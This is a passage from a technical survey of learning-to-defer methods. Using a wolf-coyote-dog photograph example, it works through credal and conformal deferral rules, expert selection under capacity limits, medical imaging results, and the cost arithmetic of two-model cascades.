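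Soen and colleagues relate this version to the standard rule applied to reweighted label probabilities. The reweighting picks out ambiguity that favours the expert, because it raises the probabilities of labels on which the expert would be right and lowers the rest. If the expert would call the photograph a coyote, the probabilities change from (0.52, 0.40, 0.08) to about (0.15, 0.83, 0.02), and the standard rule would defer. If the expert would also say "wolf", the probability of wolf would rise to 0.89 and asking the expert would gain nothing.

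It also exaggerates how good the expert is. Under the original probabilities, "coyote" is right 40% of the time and "wolf" 52%, so deferring would be a mistake. Soen and colleagues prove that their practical rule defers only where the standard rule with reweighted labels would also defer. In this example, with no fee, their rule correctly does not defer.

The method is provably consistent for zero-one loss, but when there is a fee, it needs different values of γ for the classifier and the expert. The guarantee covers one fee at a time. For other losses, the bound includes an additional error term that disappears only if the labels have no aleatoric uncertainty, so the guarantee is weaker for photographs that are truly ambiguous.

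In the experiments, the "expert" was always another neural network, usually a larger one. The methods performed similarly on clean data. With wrong labels, rare classes or a specialist as the second network, the density-ratio method usually came first or second. Deferring on low confidence and an older two-stage loss both did extremely badly on skin images with a specialist network. A simpler method, which predicts the difference between the two networks' correctness, did best in two settings but failed in a third.

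### When both numbers are intervals

The standard rule compares the classifier's chance of being right with the expert's, using a single number for each. With a credal set, the classifier's chance is an interval, which for "wolf" on the photograph at dusk runs from 0.42 to 0.60. The expert's chance is also uncertain, often more so, because a survey may have thousands of labelled photographs but only a few dozen answers from its biologist.

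Suppose the biologist was right about 17 of 20 similar photographs. The 95% confidence interval for the biologist's accuracy is 0.62 to 0.97. Subtracting a fee of 0.10 gives an interval for asking of 0.52 to 0.87, which overlaps the interval for "wolf". If the biologist had been right about 170 of 200, the interval would be about 0.79 to 0.90, or 0.69 to 0.80 after the fee. Every value in the interval for asking would then be higher than every value in the interval for "wolf", so asking would be better. Recording more of the expert's answers can therefore settle whether to defer, even if the classifier doesn't improve.

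As with two classes, one option can be better under every network even when the intervals overlap. A biologist who always recognises wolves and dogs but only half of coyotes would be right with probability 0.80, 0.75 or 0.85, depending on the network. Subtracting a fee of 0.20 leaves 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65, compared with 0.55, 0.42 and 0.60 for answering "wolf". Asking the biologist is better under every network, although the intervals, 0.55 to 0.65 and 0.42 to 0.60, overlap. A deferral rule for credal sets should therefore compare the options under each distribution before it reduces them to intervals.

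No published method appears to train a deferral rule with a credal set for the classifier and an interval for the expert. The closest methods each handle part of the problem. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) adds diagnostic uncertainty to learning to defer. For pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, its method deferred 36% of patients, while the version without uncertainty deferred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96 (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) defers whenever a conformal set contains more than one class, regardless of the experts' records, and then chooses the expert with the best record on those classes.

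*A Query Is Not a Commitment* uses the favourable confidence bound on the expert's expected loss. It may consult an expert who could turn out to be good, because the answer will also improve later decisions. With 17 correct answers out of 20 and a fee of 0.25, the favourable bound for asking is 0.72 and the unfavourable bound is 0.37. An optimistic rule would ask, while a worst-case rule would answer "wolf", whose unfavourable bound is 0.42. Optimism makes sense over a long series of photographs whose true labels eventually become known. It is harder to justify for a single patient, who bears the risk while later patients benefit.

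### Evidence from medical images

The best-known early test on clinical data evaluated CoDoC, a system that chooses between the opinion of a diagnostic model and that of a clinical workflow. This two-stage method leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and uses its confidence score to decide. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2023) compared CoDoC with breast cancer screening in the UK, where two readers examine each mammogram and arbitration settles disagreements. CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives at the same rate of missed cancers and reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%.

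Google DeepMind (2023), which helped develop CoDoC, described the medical setting as hypothetical, and the mammograms came from de-identified records. The result shows that past decisions contained enough information to divide the work better, but not how clinicians would perform if they received only the cases CoDoC passed to them, which might be harder than their usual mix.

A later system for staging liver fibrosis (scarring) from CT scans, described in *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, builds on the same idea. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at early fibrosis. The combined system reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by between 73.7% and 92.0%. On a scale where 1 means it ranks the stages perfectly, it scored 0.92 on test patients from the original source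 and 0.87 and 0.86 on two external groups.

*OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026) adds a third option, in which the human expert sees the AI's prediction. For each chest X-ray, the learned policy chooses between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. The data contain assessments of 324 X-rays by 159 radiologists under randomly assigned conditions, including with and without the AI's prediction. The score is 1 minus the distance between the reported probability of disease and the reference diagnosis (0 or 1), and involving a radiologist incurs a penalty in the same units.

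The researchers trained the policy on 259 X-rays and tested it on the other 65. They compared it with a fixed policy that used one option for every X-ray and both findings, chosen on the training data for each level of cost. The scores here are net of that cost:

| Cost of a radiologist | Finding | Share of cases with a radiologist | Learned policy | Fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Airspace opacity | 93.8% | 0.795 | 0.771 |
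| 0 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 78.5% | 0.768 | 0.743 |
| 0.02 | Airspace opacity | 53.8% | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| 0.02 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 1.5% | 0.767 | 0.723 |
| 0.05 | Airspace opacity | 7.7% | 0.716 | 0.697 |
| 0.05 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 |
| 0.10 | Airspace opacity | 0% | 0.697 | 0.697 |
| 0.10 | Cardiomediastinal abnormality | 0% | 0.768 | 0.768 |

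The fixed policy used a radiologist with AI assistance when the cost was 0 or 0.02, and the AI alone when it was higher. The learned policy never did worse than the fixed one, and Gao and colleagues did not have to retrain their model when the cost changed.

Much of the gain, however, comes from treating the two findings differently rather than from choosing the right X-rays. For cardiomediastinal abnormalities, the AI alone scored 0.768, the same as the learned policy when using radiologists had no cost. At a cost of 0.02, a simple rule that always used an assisted radiologist for airspace opacity and the AI alone for cardiomediastinal abnormalities would score 0.751 and 0.768, an average of about 0.760. The learned policy averaged 0.765 and the fixed policy 0.737, so the simple rule accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. At a cost of 0.05, the simple rule would score 0.721 on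 airspace opacity, higher than the learned policy's 0.716.

The simple rule has an advantage in this comparison because it was chosen using the test results, and differences of less than 0.01 mean little with 65 X-rays. But the comparison suggests that any deferral system should have to beat a baseline of one fixed choice for each kind of case. When asking carried no penalty, the learned policy beat that baseline on airspace opacity, by 0.795 to 0.771, so choosing case by case had some benefit.

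### Missing answers and changing experts

Most of these methods require the expert's answer for every training case, which can cost more than the deferral system saves. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a model that learns from a few of an expert's past decisions and predicts how the expert would have done on the remaining cases. An ordinary deferral method then uses these predictions in place of the missing answers. In the most extreme test, the model had only 20 examples from each expert, two for each of ten classes. The deferral systems came close to the accuracy of systems trained on all the real answers, even with experts who were not included in training.

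This experiment used simulated experts, each of whom was always right about a fixed set of classes, such as eight out of ten. A few examples per class therefore revealed most of what there was to learn about an expert. A biologist whose accuracy depends on the light, the angle and the animal's age would be much harder to predict from 20 photographs.

Another way to save money is to buy only some of the experts' answers for training. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a method that selects which expert to query for each training case, and with what probability. The method queries at most one expert per case, and the resulting system is about as accurate as one trained on every expert's answers.

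A system can also keep learning after deployment. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) estimates accuracies from expert feedback while a fixed language model is in use. But if the system stops sending cases to a biologist who makes a few early mistakes, it collects no more of the biologist's answers and cannot detect that the biologist has improved.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system whose experts may come and go or change in accuracy. The system learns only whether the chosen answer was right, so it makes some choices at random. If the model's answer of "wolf" is wrong, the system does not learn what the animal was or whether a biologist would have known. Under the paper's assumptions, the total excess loss compared with the best fixed linear rule grows at most in proportion to the number of cases to the power of two thirds,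 so the bound on the average excess per case halves when the number of cases grows eightfold. The learning is slow, and some of the random choices will send a case to someone unlikely to get it right.

### Correcting the expert's answer

The methods so far adopt whatever the expert says, so the expert's raw accuracy determines whether asking is worthwhile. But an expert who is often wrong in a predictable way can still be useful. Suppose a volunteer from Europe, where there are no wild coyotes, recognises wolves and dogs but calls every coyote a dog. Under the averaged probabilities, this volunteer has a 60% chance of labelling the dusk photograph correctly. Subtracting the fee of 0.10 leaves 0.50, less than the 0.52 for answering "wolf" without asking. But coyotes are five times as probable as dogs here, so the system could treat the volunteer's "dog" as "coyote". The final label would then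 have a 92% chance of being right, or 0.82 after the fee, so asking would be clearly worthwhile.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* develops this idea for numerical predictions. The system chooses an expert and a correction before it sees the answer. The correction depends on how far the answer turns out to be from the model's own prediction:

final prediction = expert's answer + correction(expert's answer − model's prediction).

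The experiments used a cubic polynomial as the correction. It can remove a constant bias, such as a weather forecaster's temperatures always being two degrees too high, or shrink answers that are far from the model's prediction. One correction uses only the chosen expert's history, and another pools the history of all experts, which helps when a new expert joins. The system combines the two according to how well each has worked.

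The method has to learn the corrections while it decides whom to ask, and its first corrections are poor. A simple system would attribute the resulting errors to the expert and stop asking. The method therefore allows for error from unfinished corrections when it estimates how useful the expert could be.

On four data series, one synthetic and three based on weather records, the system's average cost including fees was 1.7% to 7.3% lower than that of the best of seven methods that used answers unchanged. In a test with six prices, the system consulted an expert on 96% of cases at the lowest price and on 0.1% at fifty times that price.

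Most of the advantage seems to come from correcting the experts' answers rather than from choosing better experts to ask. When a competing method received the same correction procedure, it performed equally well on three of the four series. The experts were models or simulated sensors, whose errors tend to be more regular than a person's. Correcting a human expert requires enough recorded answers to distinguish a consistent error from chance mistakes. If the expert notices the error and stops making it, the correction will make their answers worse.

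## Choosing which expert to ask and what to send along

A survey with several biologists available needs a way to decide whom to ask as well as whether to ask. The classes still open after the classifier's prediction can help with choosing the expert. For the photograph at dusk, the classifier has already narrowed the animal down to a wolf or a coyote, so a biologist's record on dogs matters little.

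### Matching the expert to the open classes

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* turns this idea into a procedure that needs no training. It uses an existing classifier, some labelled cases for building conformal sets, and a record of each expert's past answers with the true labels. For each new case:

1. Build the conformal set. If it contains one class, accept that class.
2. If it contains several, go through each expert's past answers and keep only those where both the answer and the true label are in the set.
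3. Compute each expert's accuracy on the remaining answers. The paper calls this accuracy "segregativity" and sets it to 0 if no answers remain.
4. Send the case to the expert with the highest segregativity. Break ties by overall accuracy or by price.
5. If the set is empty, the response depends on the conformal score. With the simple score (1 minus the probability), an empty set usually means a very ambiguous case, which goes to the expert with the best overall accuracy. With scores that add up probabilities from the top of the ranking, it usually means a very confident model, so the model answers.

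Steps 2 to 4 would work just as well with undominated classes, and step 5 would be unnecessary because at least one class is always undominated. The paper tested only conformal sets.

Suppose two biologists have each labelled 20 wolves, 20 coyotes and 20 dogs:

| True species | First biologist's answers (wolf, coyote, dog) | Second biologist's answers (wolf, coyote, dog) |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 15, 5, 0 | 18, 1, 1 |
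| Coyote | 5, 14, 1 | 1, 17, 2 |
| Dog | 0, 0, 20 | 5, 5, 10 |

The first biologist is better overall, with 49 correct answers out of 60 against the second's 45. But if the set is "wolf or coyote", the photograph goes to the second biologist, whose segregativity is 35/37, or 95%, against 29/39, or 74%, for the first.

A weakness of step 2 is that it discards the three photographs where the second biologist called a wolf or a coyote a dog. Counting them as errors would reduce the score to 35/40, or 88%. The volunteer who calls every coyote a dog would even get a perfect segregativity, because only the wolves would remain. Making the volunteer choose between wolf and coyote would not solve the problem, since the record doesn't show which they would choose for a coyote. A safer score would keep every past case whose true label is in the set and count answers outside the set as errors.

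The estimates also depend on few cases. Suppose one biologist's true accuracy on wolves and coyotes is 95% and another's is 75%, and the weaker one wins ties because of a better overall record. The procedure would choose the weaker biologist about a third of the time with five relevant past answers from each, 16% of the time with ten, and less than 1% of the time with 40. A large pool of experts makes this worse, because among twenty biologists who are each right 75% of the time, at least one will almost certainly have a perfect record on five photographs.

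The paper's experiments used 80 past answers per class from each expert on CIFAR10-H, a set of small photographs in ten classes labelled by 2,571 people. They used 20 per class on HAM10000, a set of skin images in seven classes with nine simulated experts. The strongest competitor was a method by Verma and colleagues that learns to defer to several experts, starting from a pretrained classifier. These are the results for one of the three networks tested:

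| | CIFAR10-H accuracy | CIFAR10-H cases deferred | HAM10000 accuracy | HAM10000 cases deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 91.7% | 0% | 81.2% | 0% |
| Best single expert | 99.0% | 100% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Learned deferral | 99.6% | 100% | 89.2% | 15% |
| Segregativity | 99.2% | 49% | 89.6% | 39% |

Segregativity used 1,500 answers per expert on CIFAR10-H and 840 on HAM10000, including those used to choose the coverage level. The learned method used 50,000 and 8,000. The researchers estimate that the learned method needs about 11,000 to 18,000 answers per expert on CIFAR10-H to reliably outperform segregativity.

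If the coverage level is too high, the sets contain nearly every class and the procedure just picks the best expert overall. If it is too low, the model answers too many cases itself. With the simple score, however, lowering coverage further eventually produces more empty sets, and deferral increases again.

The procedure assumes that an expert is equally accurate on all cases of a class, but a biologist may recognise coyotes well by day and badly at dusk. The CIFAR10-H comparison could not fully test this assumption because the researchers simulated the experts' answers on the training images from their error rates for each class. The training data therefore contained no differences in accuracy within a class for the learned method to learn from.

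### Asking several experts

When an extra opinion costs almost nothing, a system can ask more than one expert. Verma and colleagues proposed conformal sets of experts instead of classes, so the number of experts asked varies from case to case. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, use the set of classes still considered possible to decide which experts' opinions to count.

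In this method, every expert first gives a label. For each class still in the set, the algorithm takes the probability of each expert's answer if that class were the true one, rescales it to the classes in the set, and converts it to odds. It then multiplies the odds that exceed 1 and picks the class with the largest product as a provisional label. The experts whose odds for that label exceed 1 choose again, only from the set, and their majority vote determines the final label.

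Suppose a biologist who tells wolves from coyotes with 90% accuracy answers "coyote", and three others with 65% accuracy answer "wolf". The odds are 9 for coyote and 1.86 × 1.86 × 1.86 = 6.4 for wolf, so the algorithm keeps only the first biologist, although a simple majority would choose wolf. If two more biologists with 65% accuracy also answered "wolf", the odds for wolf would rise to 22 and exceed those for coyote.

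Multiplying the odds is correct only if the experts' errors are independent. If all five learned from the same field guide and always make the same mistakes, their answers should count as one opinion with odds of 1.86, and coyote should still be the chosen label. Paat and Shen acknowledge that the independence assumption may fail. The disagreements among lynx and bobcat experts came from ambiguous pictures, which could easily mislead several people in the same way.

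In simulations based on real answers to CIFAR-10H images, the method with five experts was right 98.5% of the time. The classifier alone scored 96.3%, a single expert about 95.2%, and the best earlier method for combining several experts 97.9%. The conformal sets included the correct class almost 100% of the time, with an average of only about four of the ten classes per set. On a second dataset of distorted images, the method did better than using all the experts or a random group of them.

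These experiments used the experts' error rates to simulate the final choices, so nobody chose from a shortened list. The method also doesn't reduce the number of people who look at each case, because it needs a first answer from all of them.

### Why adding experts can make a system worse

*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that adding experts to the pool can hurt when a network learns to classify and to choose experts at the same time, even though a system can always ignore the new experts.

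In one experiment, a network was trained on ImageNet photographs with simulated experts on dogs, each specialising in five breeds. As the number of experts grew from 4 to 20, the system's error rate rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with the one-versus-all loss. The classifier was underfitting, meaning it failed to learn patterns in its training data.

With several experts, the softmax loss divides each class's probability by 1 plus the sum of the experts' chances of being right. For the photograph at dusk, going from one expert to ten, each right 85% of the time, raises the divisor from 1.85 to 9.5 and lowers the shares of wolf and coyote from 0.28 and 0.22 to 0.055 and 0.042. Wolf's share is still larger, but by so little that a network trained on limited data can easily get the order wrong.

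This explanation fits the softmax loss better than the one-versus-all loss, which has no common divisor. Montreuil and colleagues show that the experts' answers do not directly affect the class scores under the one-versus-all loss. The damage under this loss more likely comes through the network layers that classes and experts share.

To fix this, Liu and colleagues propose a loss called PiCCE, which rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. The divisor is then 1 plus the chance that at least one expert is right. It never exceeds 2, so the shares of wolf and coyote are at least 0.26 and 0.20. With this loss, the error in the dog experiment stayed between 41% and 43% for any number of experts.

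PiCCE also helped with real experts on the two datasets that had human answers. On MiceBone, going from two experts to eight raised the softmax version's error from 15.2% to 16.7%, while PiCCE's error fell from 15.2% to 13.4%. On Chaoyang, the error rose from 1.3% to 3.4% without PiCCE and from 1.2% to 2.0% with it.

But PiCCE is the loss that can starve a rare specialist of cases. In a simulation by Montreuil and colleagues, it never chose the specialist on cases that a generalist also got right, whereas their own loss, with a separate output for each expert, did so 99.4% of the time. They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing numbers of redundant simulated experts:

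| System accuracy | 8 experts | 16 experts | 32 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax loss | 81.5% | 79.0% | 71.2% |
| One-versus-all loss | 90.1% | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| PiCCE | 85.8% | 86.0% | 85.9% |
| Separate outputs | 91.8% | 91.9% | 91.9% |
| Classifier without experts | 91.0% | 91.1% | 90.8% |

PiCCE stopped the decline, but only the loss with separate outputs did better than having no experts. The problem nearly disappeared when Montreuil and colleagues kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only a final layer on real people's answers. With 5 to 20 answers per image, all the losses in the table scored between 95.5% and 96.2%. Keeping the classifier fixed therefore seems a simple way to prevent underfitting, and the segregativity procedure already keeps it fixed.

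### Limited time and limited queries

Sending every wolf-or-coyote photograph to the best biologist would soon overload that person. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, limit each expert to a fixed share of cases in the long run. They prove that the best policy takes each expert's chance of being right on a case, subtracts a constant specific to that expert, and assigns the case to the expert with the highest result. The constant is a shadow price, the value of that expert's time for other cases.

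Suppose a specialist can take only one of three photographs and a generalist takes the others:

| | Specialist's chance of being right | Generalist's chance of being right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First photograph | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Second photograph | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| Third photograph | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The specialist should take the third photograph, where the difference is largest, even though the specialist is most likely to get that one wrong. The expected number of correct labels is then 2.52, compared with 2.24 if the specialist takes the first photograph. Any shadow price between 0.20 and 0.30 produces this assignment.

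The right penalty for each expert is unknown in advance, so Wu and colleagues keep a counter for each one. If an expert's share is 20%, each assigned case adds 0.8 to the counter, and each case sent elsewhere subtracts 0.2, down to a minimum of zero. The system subtracts half the counter from the expert's estimated accuracy. One assignment lowers the expert's score by 0.4 on the next case, and the penalty disappears after four cases sent elsewhere.

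In tests with classifiers, language models and a human annotator paired with a neural network, this method made fewer errors than random assignment with the same shares, though random assignment is a weak baseline. The quotas also ensure that every expert continues to receive cases, so a few early mistakes cannot permanently remove a biologist from the system. Assigning 100 cases at a time reduced errors a little further but caused a delay.

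Long-run shares do not prevent a backlog on a busy day. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the penalty for deferring depends on the current state of the system, so it is higher for a photograph when the biologist already has fifty waiting. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses the expert's workload so far as an input, so the predicted accuracy can change as the work accumulates. It also sets lower and upper limits on the total workload.

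Collecting answers for training takes up experts' time too. The method in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* keeps every assignment rule that fits the answers collected so far. For each training case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to ask that expert if the remaining rules differ on them. It gives more weight to answers that were unlikely to be collected, which keeps the estimated loss unbiased.

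On ten datasets, this method needed 35% to 40% of all possible answers when there were two classes and under 30% when there were more. Much of the reduction comes from asking at most one expert per case. The experiments had one expert per class, so with two classes this limit alone halves the number of questions. The experts were simulated, and were always right about their own class and guessed otherwise.

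### Choosing the expert and the information together

An expert's accuracy also depends on what information the expert receives. The survey could send a biologist the photograph alone, or add the camera's location, a cast of the tracks or the list of open classes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for choosing the expert and one extra source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. The best pair has the lowest expected loss plus fees, and sending no extra information is also an option.

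Here are the expected errors of two biologists who each charge 0.05, with the total cost in brackets:

| | Photograph only | With location, fee 0.04 | With track cast, fee 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 0.20 (0.25) | 0.18 (0.27) | 0.14 (0.29) |
| Tracking specialist | 0.30 (0.35) | 0.27 (0.36) | 0.03 (0.18) |

A system that first chose the better biologist for the photograph alone would pick the generalist. Neither source reduces the generalist's error by more than its fee, so the system would send only the photograph, for a total of 0.25. Choosing the biologist and the source together leads to the tracking specialist with the cast, for a total of 0.18.

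Training one score to choose the expert and another to choose the information can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose one expert's total cost is 0.10 without a source and 0.90 with it, and another's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first expert without the source. But one natural loss, which multiplies the two scores' exponential losses, ranks each expert by twice the square root of the product of the two costs. The first expert gets 0.60 and the second gets 0.40, so the system picks the second. It rejects the first because of the high total cost with the source, even though it would never have sent that expert the source.

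Montreuil and colleagues' method estimates the error of each pair of expert and extra information by comparing it with a reference expert who receives no extra information. If the reference is wrong on 20% of cases, and a pair is wrong on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of the cases it gets wrong, the pair's overall error is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. The reference's answers are available for every training case, so even cases without extra information improve the estimate.

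In tests on checking factual claims and detecting fraud, this method had the lowest average cost at every fee level, but the margins were small. At one fee level for each task, the average costs of this method and a standard loss over all pairs were 0.576 and 0.584 for checking claims, and 0.253 and 0.258 for detecting fraud. Buying one source for each of many training cases usually worked better than buying all four for fewer cases.

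All the experts in these tests were models, which can judge the same case with each source in turn, unaffected by the others. A biologist who has seen the track cast can't forget it before judging the photograph with only the location, so human training data would need different people, or different photographs, for each source.

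## Passing the case to a larger model

A larger model can give the second opinion instead of a biologist. It responds in seconds and little backlog builds up, so a survey can use it far more often. But it usually receives the same photograph as the small model and may have been trained on similar data, so the two often fail on the same cases.

In a two-model cascade, the small model processes every case first. Usually, its answer stands if its highest class probability reaches a threshold, and otherwise the large model answers. *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann, 2026) uses a threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, the photograph taken at dusk would go to the large model, because the averaged probability of wolf is 0.52.

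### The error of a two-model cascade

Let D be 1 if the small model defers a case and 0 if it answers. Let S be 1 if the small model's answer is wrong, and L be 1 if the large model's answer is wrong. The cascade makes a mistake if the small model keeps a case and gets it wrong, or defers a case that the large model gets wrong:

cascade error = E[(1 − D) · S + D · L] = E[S] − E[D · S] + E[D · L].

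The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance. If d is the deferral rate and e(S) and e(L) are the two models' error rates, then E[D · S] = d · e(S) + Cov(D, S), and the same holds for L. Substituting gives

cascade error = (1 − d) · e(S) + d · e(L) − Cov(D, S) + Cov(D, L).

Zellinger and Thomson (2025) prove this formula in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*. The first two terms are the error rate of a cascade that defers cases at random. The third term is the benefit of deferring cases that the small model would get wrong, and the fourth is the harm from deferring cases that are also difficult for the large model.

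Suppose a survey has 1,000 photographs and the small model defers 250 of them:

| | All 1,000 | 750 kept | 250 deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's errors | 150 | 40 | 110 |
| Large model's errors | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The cascade makes 40 errors on the photographs it keeps and 60 on those it defers, for a total of 100. The formula starts with the error rate under random deferral, 0.75 × 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.1325. It subtracts the covariance between deferral and the small model's errors, 0.110 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.0725, and adds the covariance between deferral and the large model's errors, 0.060 − 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.040. The result is 0.1325 − 0.0725 + 0.040 = 0.100.

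The large model's error rate on the deferred photographs is 24%, compared with its average of 8%, because the small model defers the difficult ones. An estimate based on the average would be too low, at 20 errors on the deferred photographs and 60 in total.

Zellinger and Thomson expect the covariance with the large model's errors to be much smaller than the other covariance in practice. This seems to hold in an example from *UCCI* (Kotte, 2026), where two language models extracted camera settings from search queries. The larger model had an F1 score of 0.928 on the deferred queries, compared with 0.932 on all queries. The assumption is riskier for wildlife photographs, since a blurred silhouette is difficult for a model of any size.

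### When a cascade is worth its cost

If the small model costs 1 per photograph and the large model costs 20, the cascade costs 1,000 + 250 × 20 = 6,000:

| | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 150 | 1,000 |
| Cascade | 100 | 6,000 |
| Large model alone | 80 | 20,000 |

Compared with the small model alone, the cascade avoids 50 errors for the cost of 5,000 extra small-model runs, or 100 runs per error. Using the large model for everything avoids another 20 errors for the cost of 14,000 more runs, or 700 per error. The cascade is therefore the best of the three if an error costs between 100 and 700 times as much as one small-model run. If a run costs a hundredth of a cent, that range is only 1 to 7 cents.

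Zellinger and Thomson found a similarly low limit when they tested language models available in 2025 on difficult mathematics questions. If waiting cost nothing, the large model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than $0.10. Because the large model was slow, the limit rose to $10 when a minute of waiting cost $0.50, and to $1,000 when a minute cost $10. They use malpractice payouts to estimate that a diagnostic error costs about $333, a figure that leaves out harm to patients who never sue. By that estimate, a hospital would usually do better to use the large model alone unless delays are very expensive.

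The exception was the cascade with Llama 3.1 405B as the first model, which beat the large model alone in most of the scenarios tested, including some where an error cost as much as $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B was less accurate by itself than one of the other first models, but it was better at judging whether its own answers were correct, so its deferrals had a higher covariance with its errors. It also graded the answers in this study, which may have made its self-assessments look better than they were.

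### Deferring when several classes stay open

A cascade can defer whenever more than one class is undominated, instead of using a confidence threshold. If the small model is an ensemble of networks, this is the same as deferring whenever the networks disagree about the most probable class (ignoring ties), so the cascade only needs to compare their top choices. If every network ranks wolf first, wolf dominates all the other classes. If one network ranks wolf first and another ranks coyote first, no class can dominate wolf or coyote, so the cascade defers.

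This trigger and the confidence threshold can lead to opposite decisions:

| Probabilities of wolf, coyote and dog | Average for wolf | Threshold of 0.7 | Undominated classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three networks: (0.50, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.50 | Defer | Answer "wolf" |
| Two networks: (0.95, 0.04, 0.01); one network: (0.30, 0.65, 0.05) | 0.73 | Answer "wolf" | Defer |

The disagreement between the networks in the second row suggests that a better model could help. In the first row, the networks' predictions all indicate that the photograph is ambiguous. So not passing it on saves the large model's cost of 20 and probably loses little accuracy, unless all three networks missed the same cue.

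An ensemble also increases the computation in the first stage. Three small networks would use 3 units per photograph, so the cascade would use 8,000 units instead of 6,000 at the same deferral rate.

Conformal sets can also be used to decide when to pass a case to another model. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) describes CP-Router, which builds a conformal set for each multiple-choice question. If the set contains one option, a standard language model answers the question. If it contains several, the question goes to a model that uses more computation to reason at length before answering. With a conformal threshold of 0.65, this method would defer the photograph in the first row of the table and keep the one in the second.

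Two different models can also check each other. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) used cheap models to judge whether a text contained a particular type of false or unsupported statement. One of their methods calls two models first and a third only if the first two disagree. With two possible verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority vote of all three, since the third vote can't overturn an agreement. It costs less, but it can't catch an error that the first two models share.

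They also tested a cascade in which the most accurate of the cheap models passes its least confident cases to weaker ones. For three of the five types of error, the cascade was 1.9 to 3.3 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. It matched or exceeded a much more expensive generative model at 1% to 3% of the cost. These results are optimistic, because they chose the best of 36 combinations of deferral rates using the test items themselves. Still, the formula shows that a second model can be worse on average and reduce errors, as long as it does better than the first model on the cases it receives.

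### A rule that answers only when one candidate is left

Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, use a credal set to decide whether a language model should answer a question. They train five adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the same base model. The adapters differ in their training settings and in the sample of data they learn from, and each one assigns a probability to every candidate answer. The decision then takes four steps:

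1. Find the lowest and highest probability of each candidate across the adapters.
2. Take the largest of the lowest probabilities.
3. Discard every candidate whose highest probability is below that number.
4. If one candidate is left, commit to it. Otherwise, present all the remaining candidates.

For the photograph at dusk, the number in step 2 is wolf's 0.42, so the rule would discard dog and present "wolf or coyote".

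Like the methods that keep only the box, the rule compares only the ends of the intervals, so it can present a candidate even when another candidate beats it under every adapter.

Open-ended questions need extra steps because different wordings can express the same answer. The method generates several possible answers, groups two of them only if every adapter classifies them as equivalent, and adds up the probabilities in each group. Some probability always belongs to answers that were not generated. The method adds all of it to the upper bound of every group, which makes the model less likely to commit to an answer.

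On multiple-choice questions, the models committed in 73% to 91% of cases and were right in 89% to 98% of those. The sets contained 1.1 to 1.5 options on average and included the correct one for 89% to 98% of questions. On CoQA, a set of open-ended questions about a passage, the models committed in 31% to 48% of cases and were right in more than 90% of those. When the researchers replaced the passage with a wrong one, the models committed in only 4% to 8% of cases.

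The researchers compared this with averaging the same five adapters and answering when the averaged distribution was concentrated enough. They set that threshold so that both methods answered equally often with the correct passages. With the wrong passages, the averaging method answered more often for two of the three base models, and more than twice as often for one of them. With the correct passages, however, the two methods were about equally accurate. The main advantage of the credal rule is that it needs no threshold tuning.

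The choice of adapters still affects how often the model commits to an answer. Adding an adapter can only widen the intervals, so a developer who wants more answers could use fewer or more similar adapters. In the researchers' tests, the effect levelled off at four adapters. All the adapters share one base model, so an error in that model can also lead them all to the same wrong prediction.

This rule presents the remaining answers to the user and does not call a larger model. A developer could use it to decide when to pass a question to one, but Manchingal and colleagues did not test such a cascade. Suppose each adapter uses 1 unit of compute per question and the larger model uses 20. At the commitment rates above, the cascade would use 6.8 to 10.4 units per multiple-choice question on average. For CoQA, it would use at least 15.4 to 18.8, almost as much as sending every question to the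 larger model.

### Calibrated thresholds and conformal guarantees

A confidence threshold of 0.7 doesn't imply the same accuracy for every model, because one model may be right 60% of the time when its highest probability is 0.7 and another 85% of the time. Calibration uses held-out cases to adjust a model's probabilities so that they match its observed accuracy. The simplest method, temperature scaling, divides the model's raw scores by one constant before converting them to probabilities.

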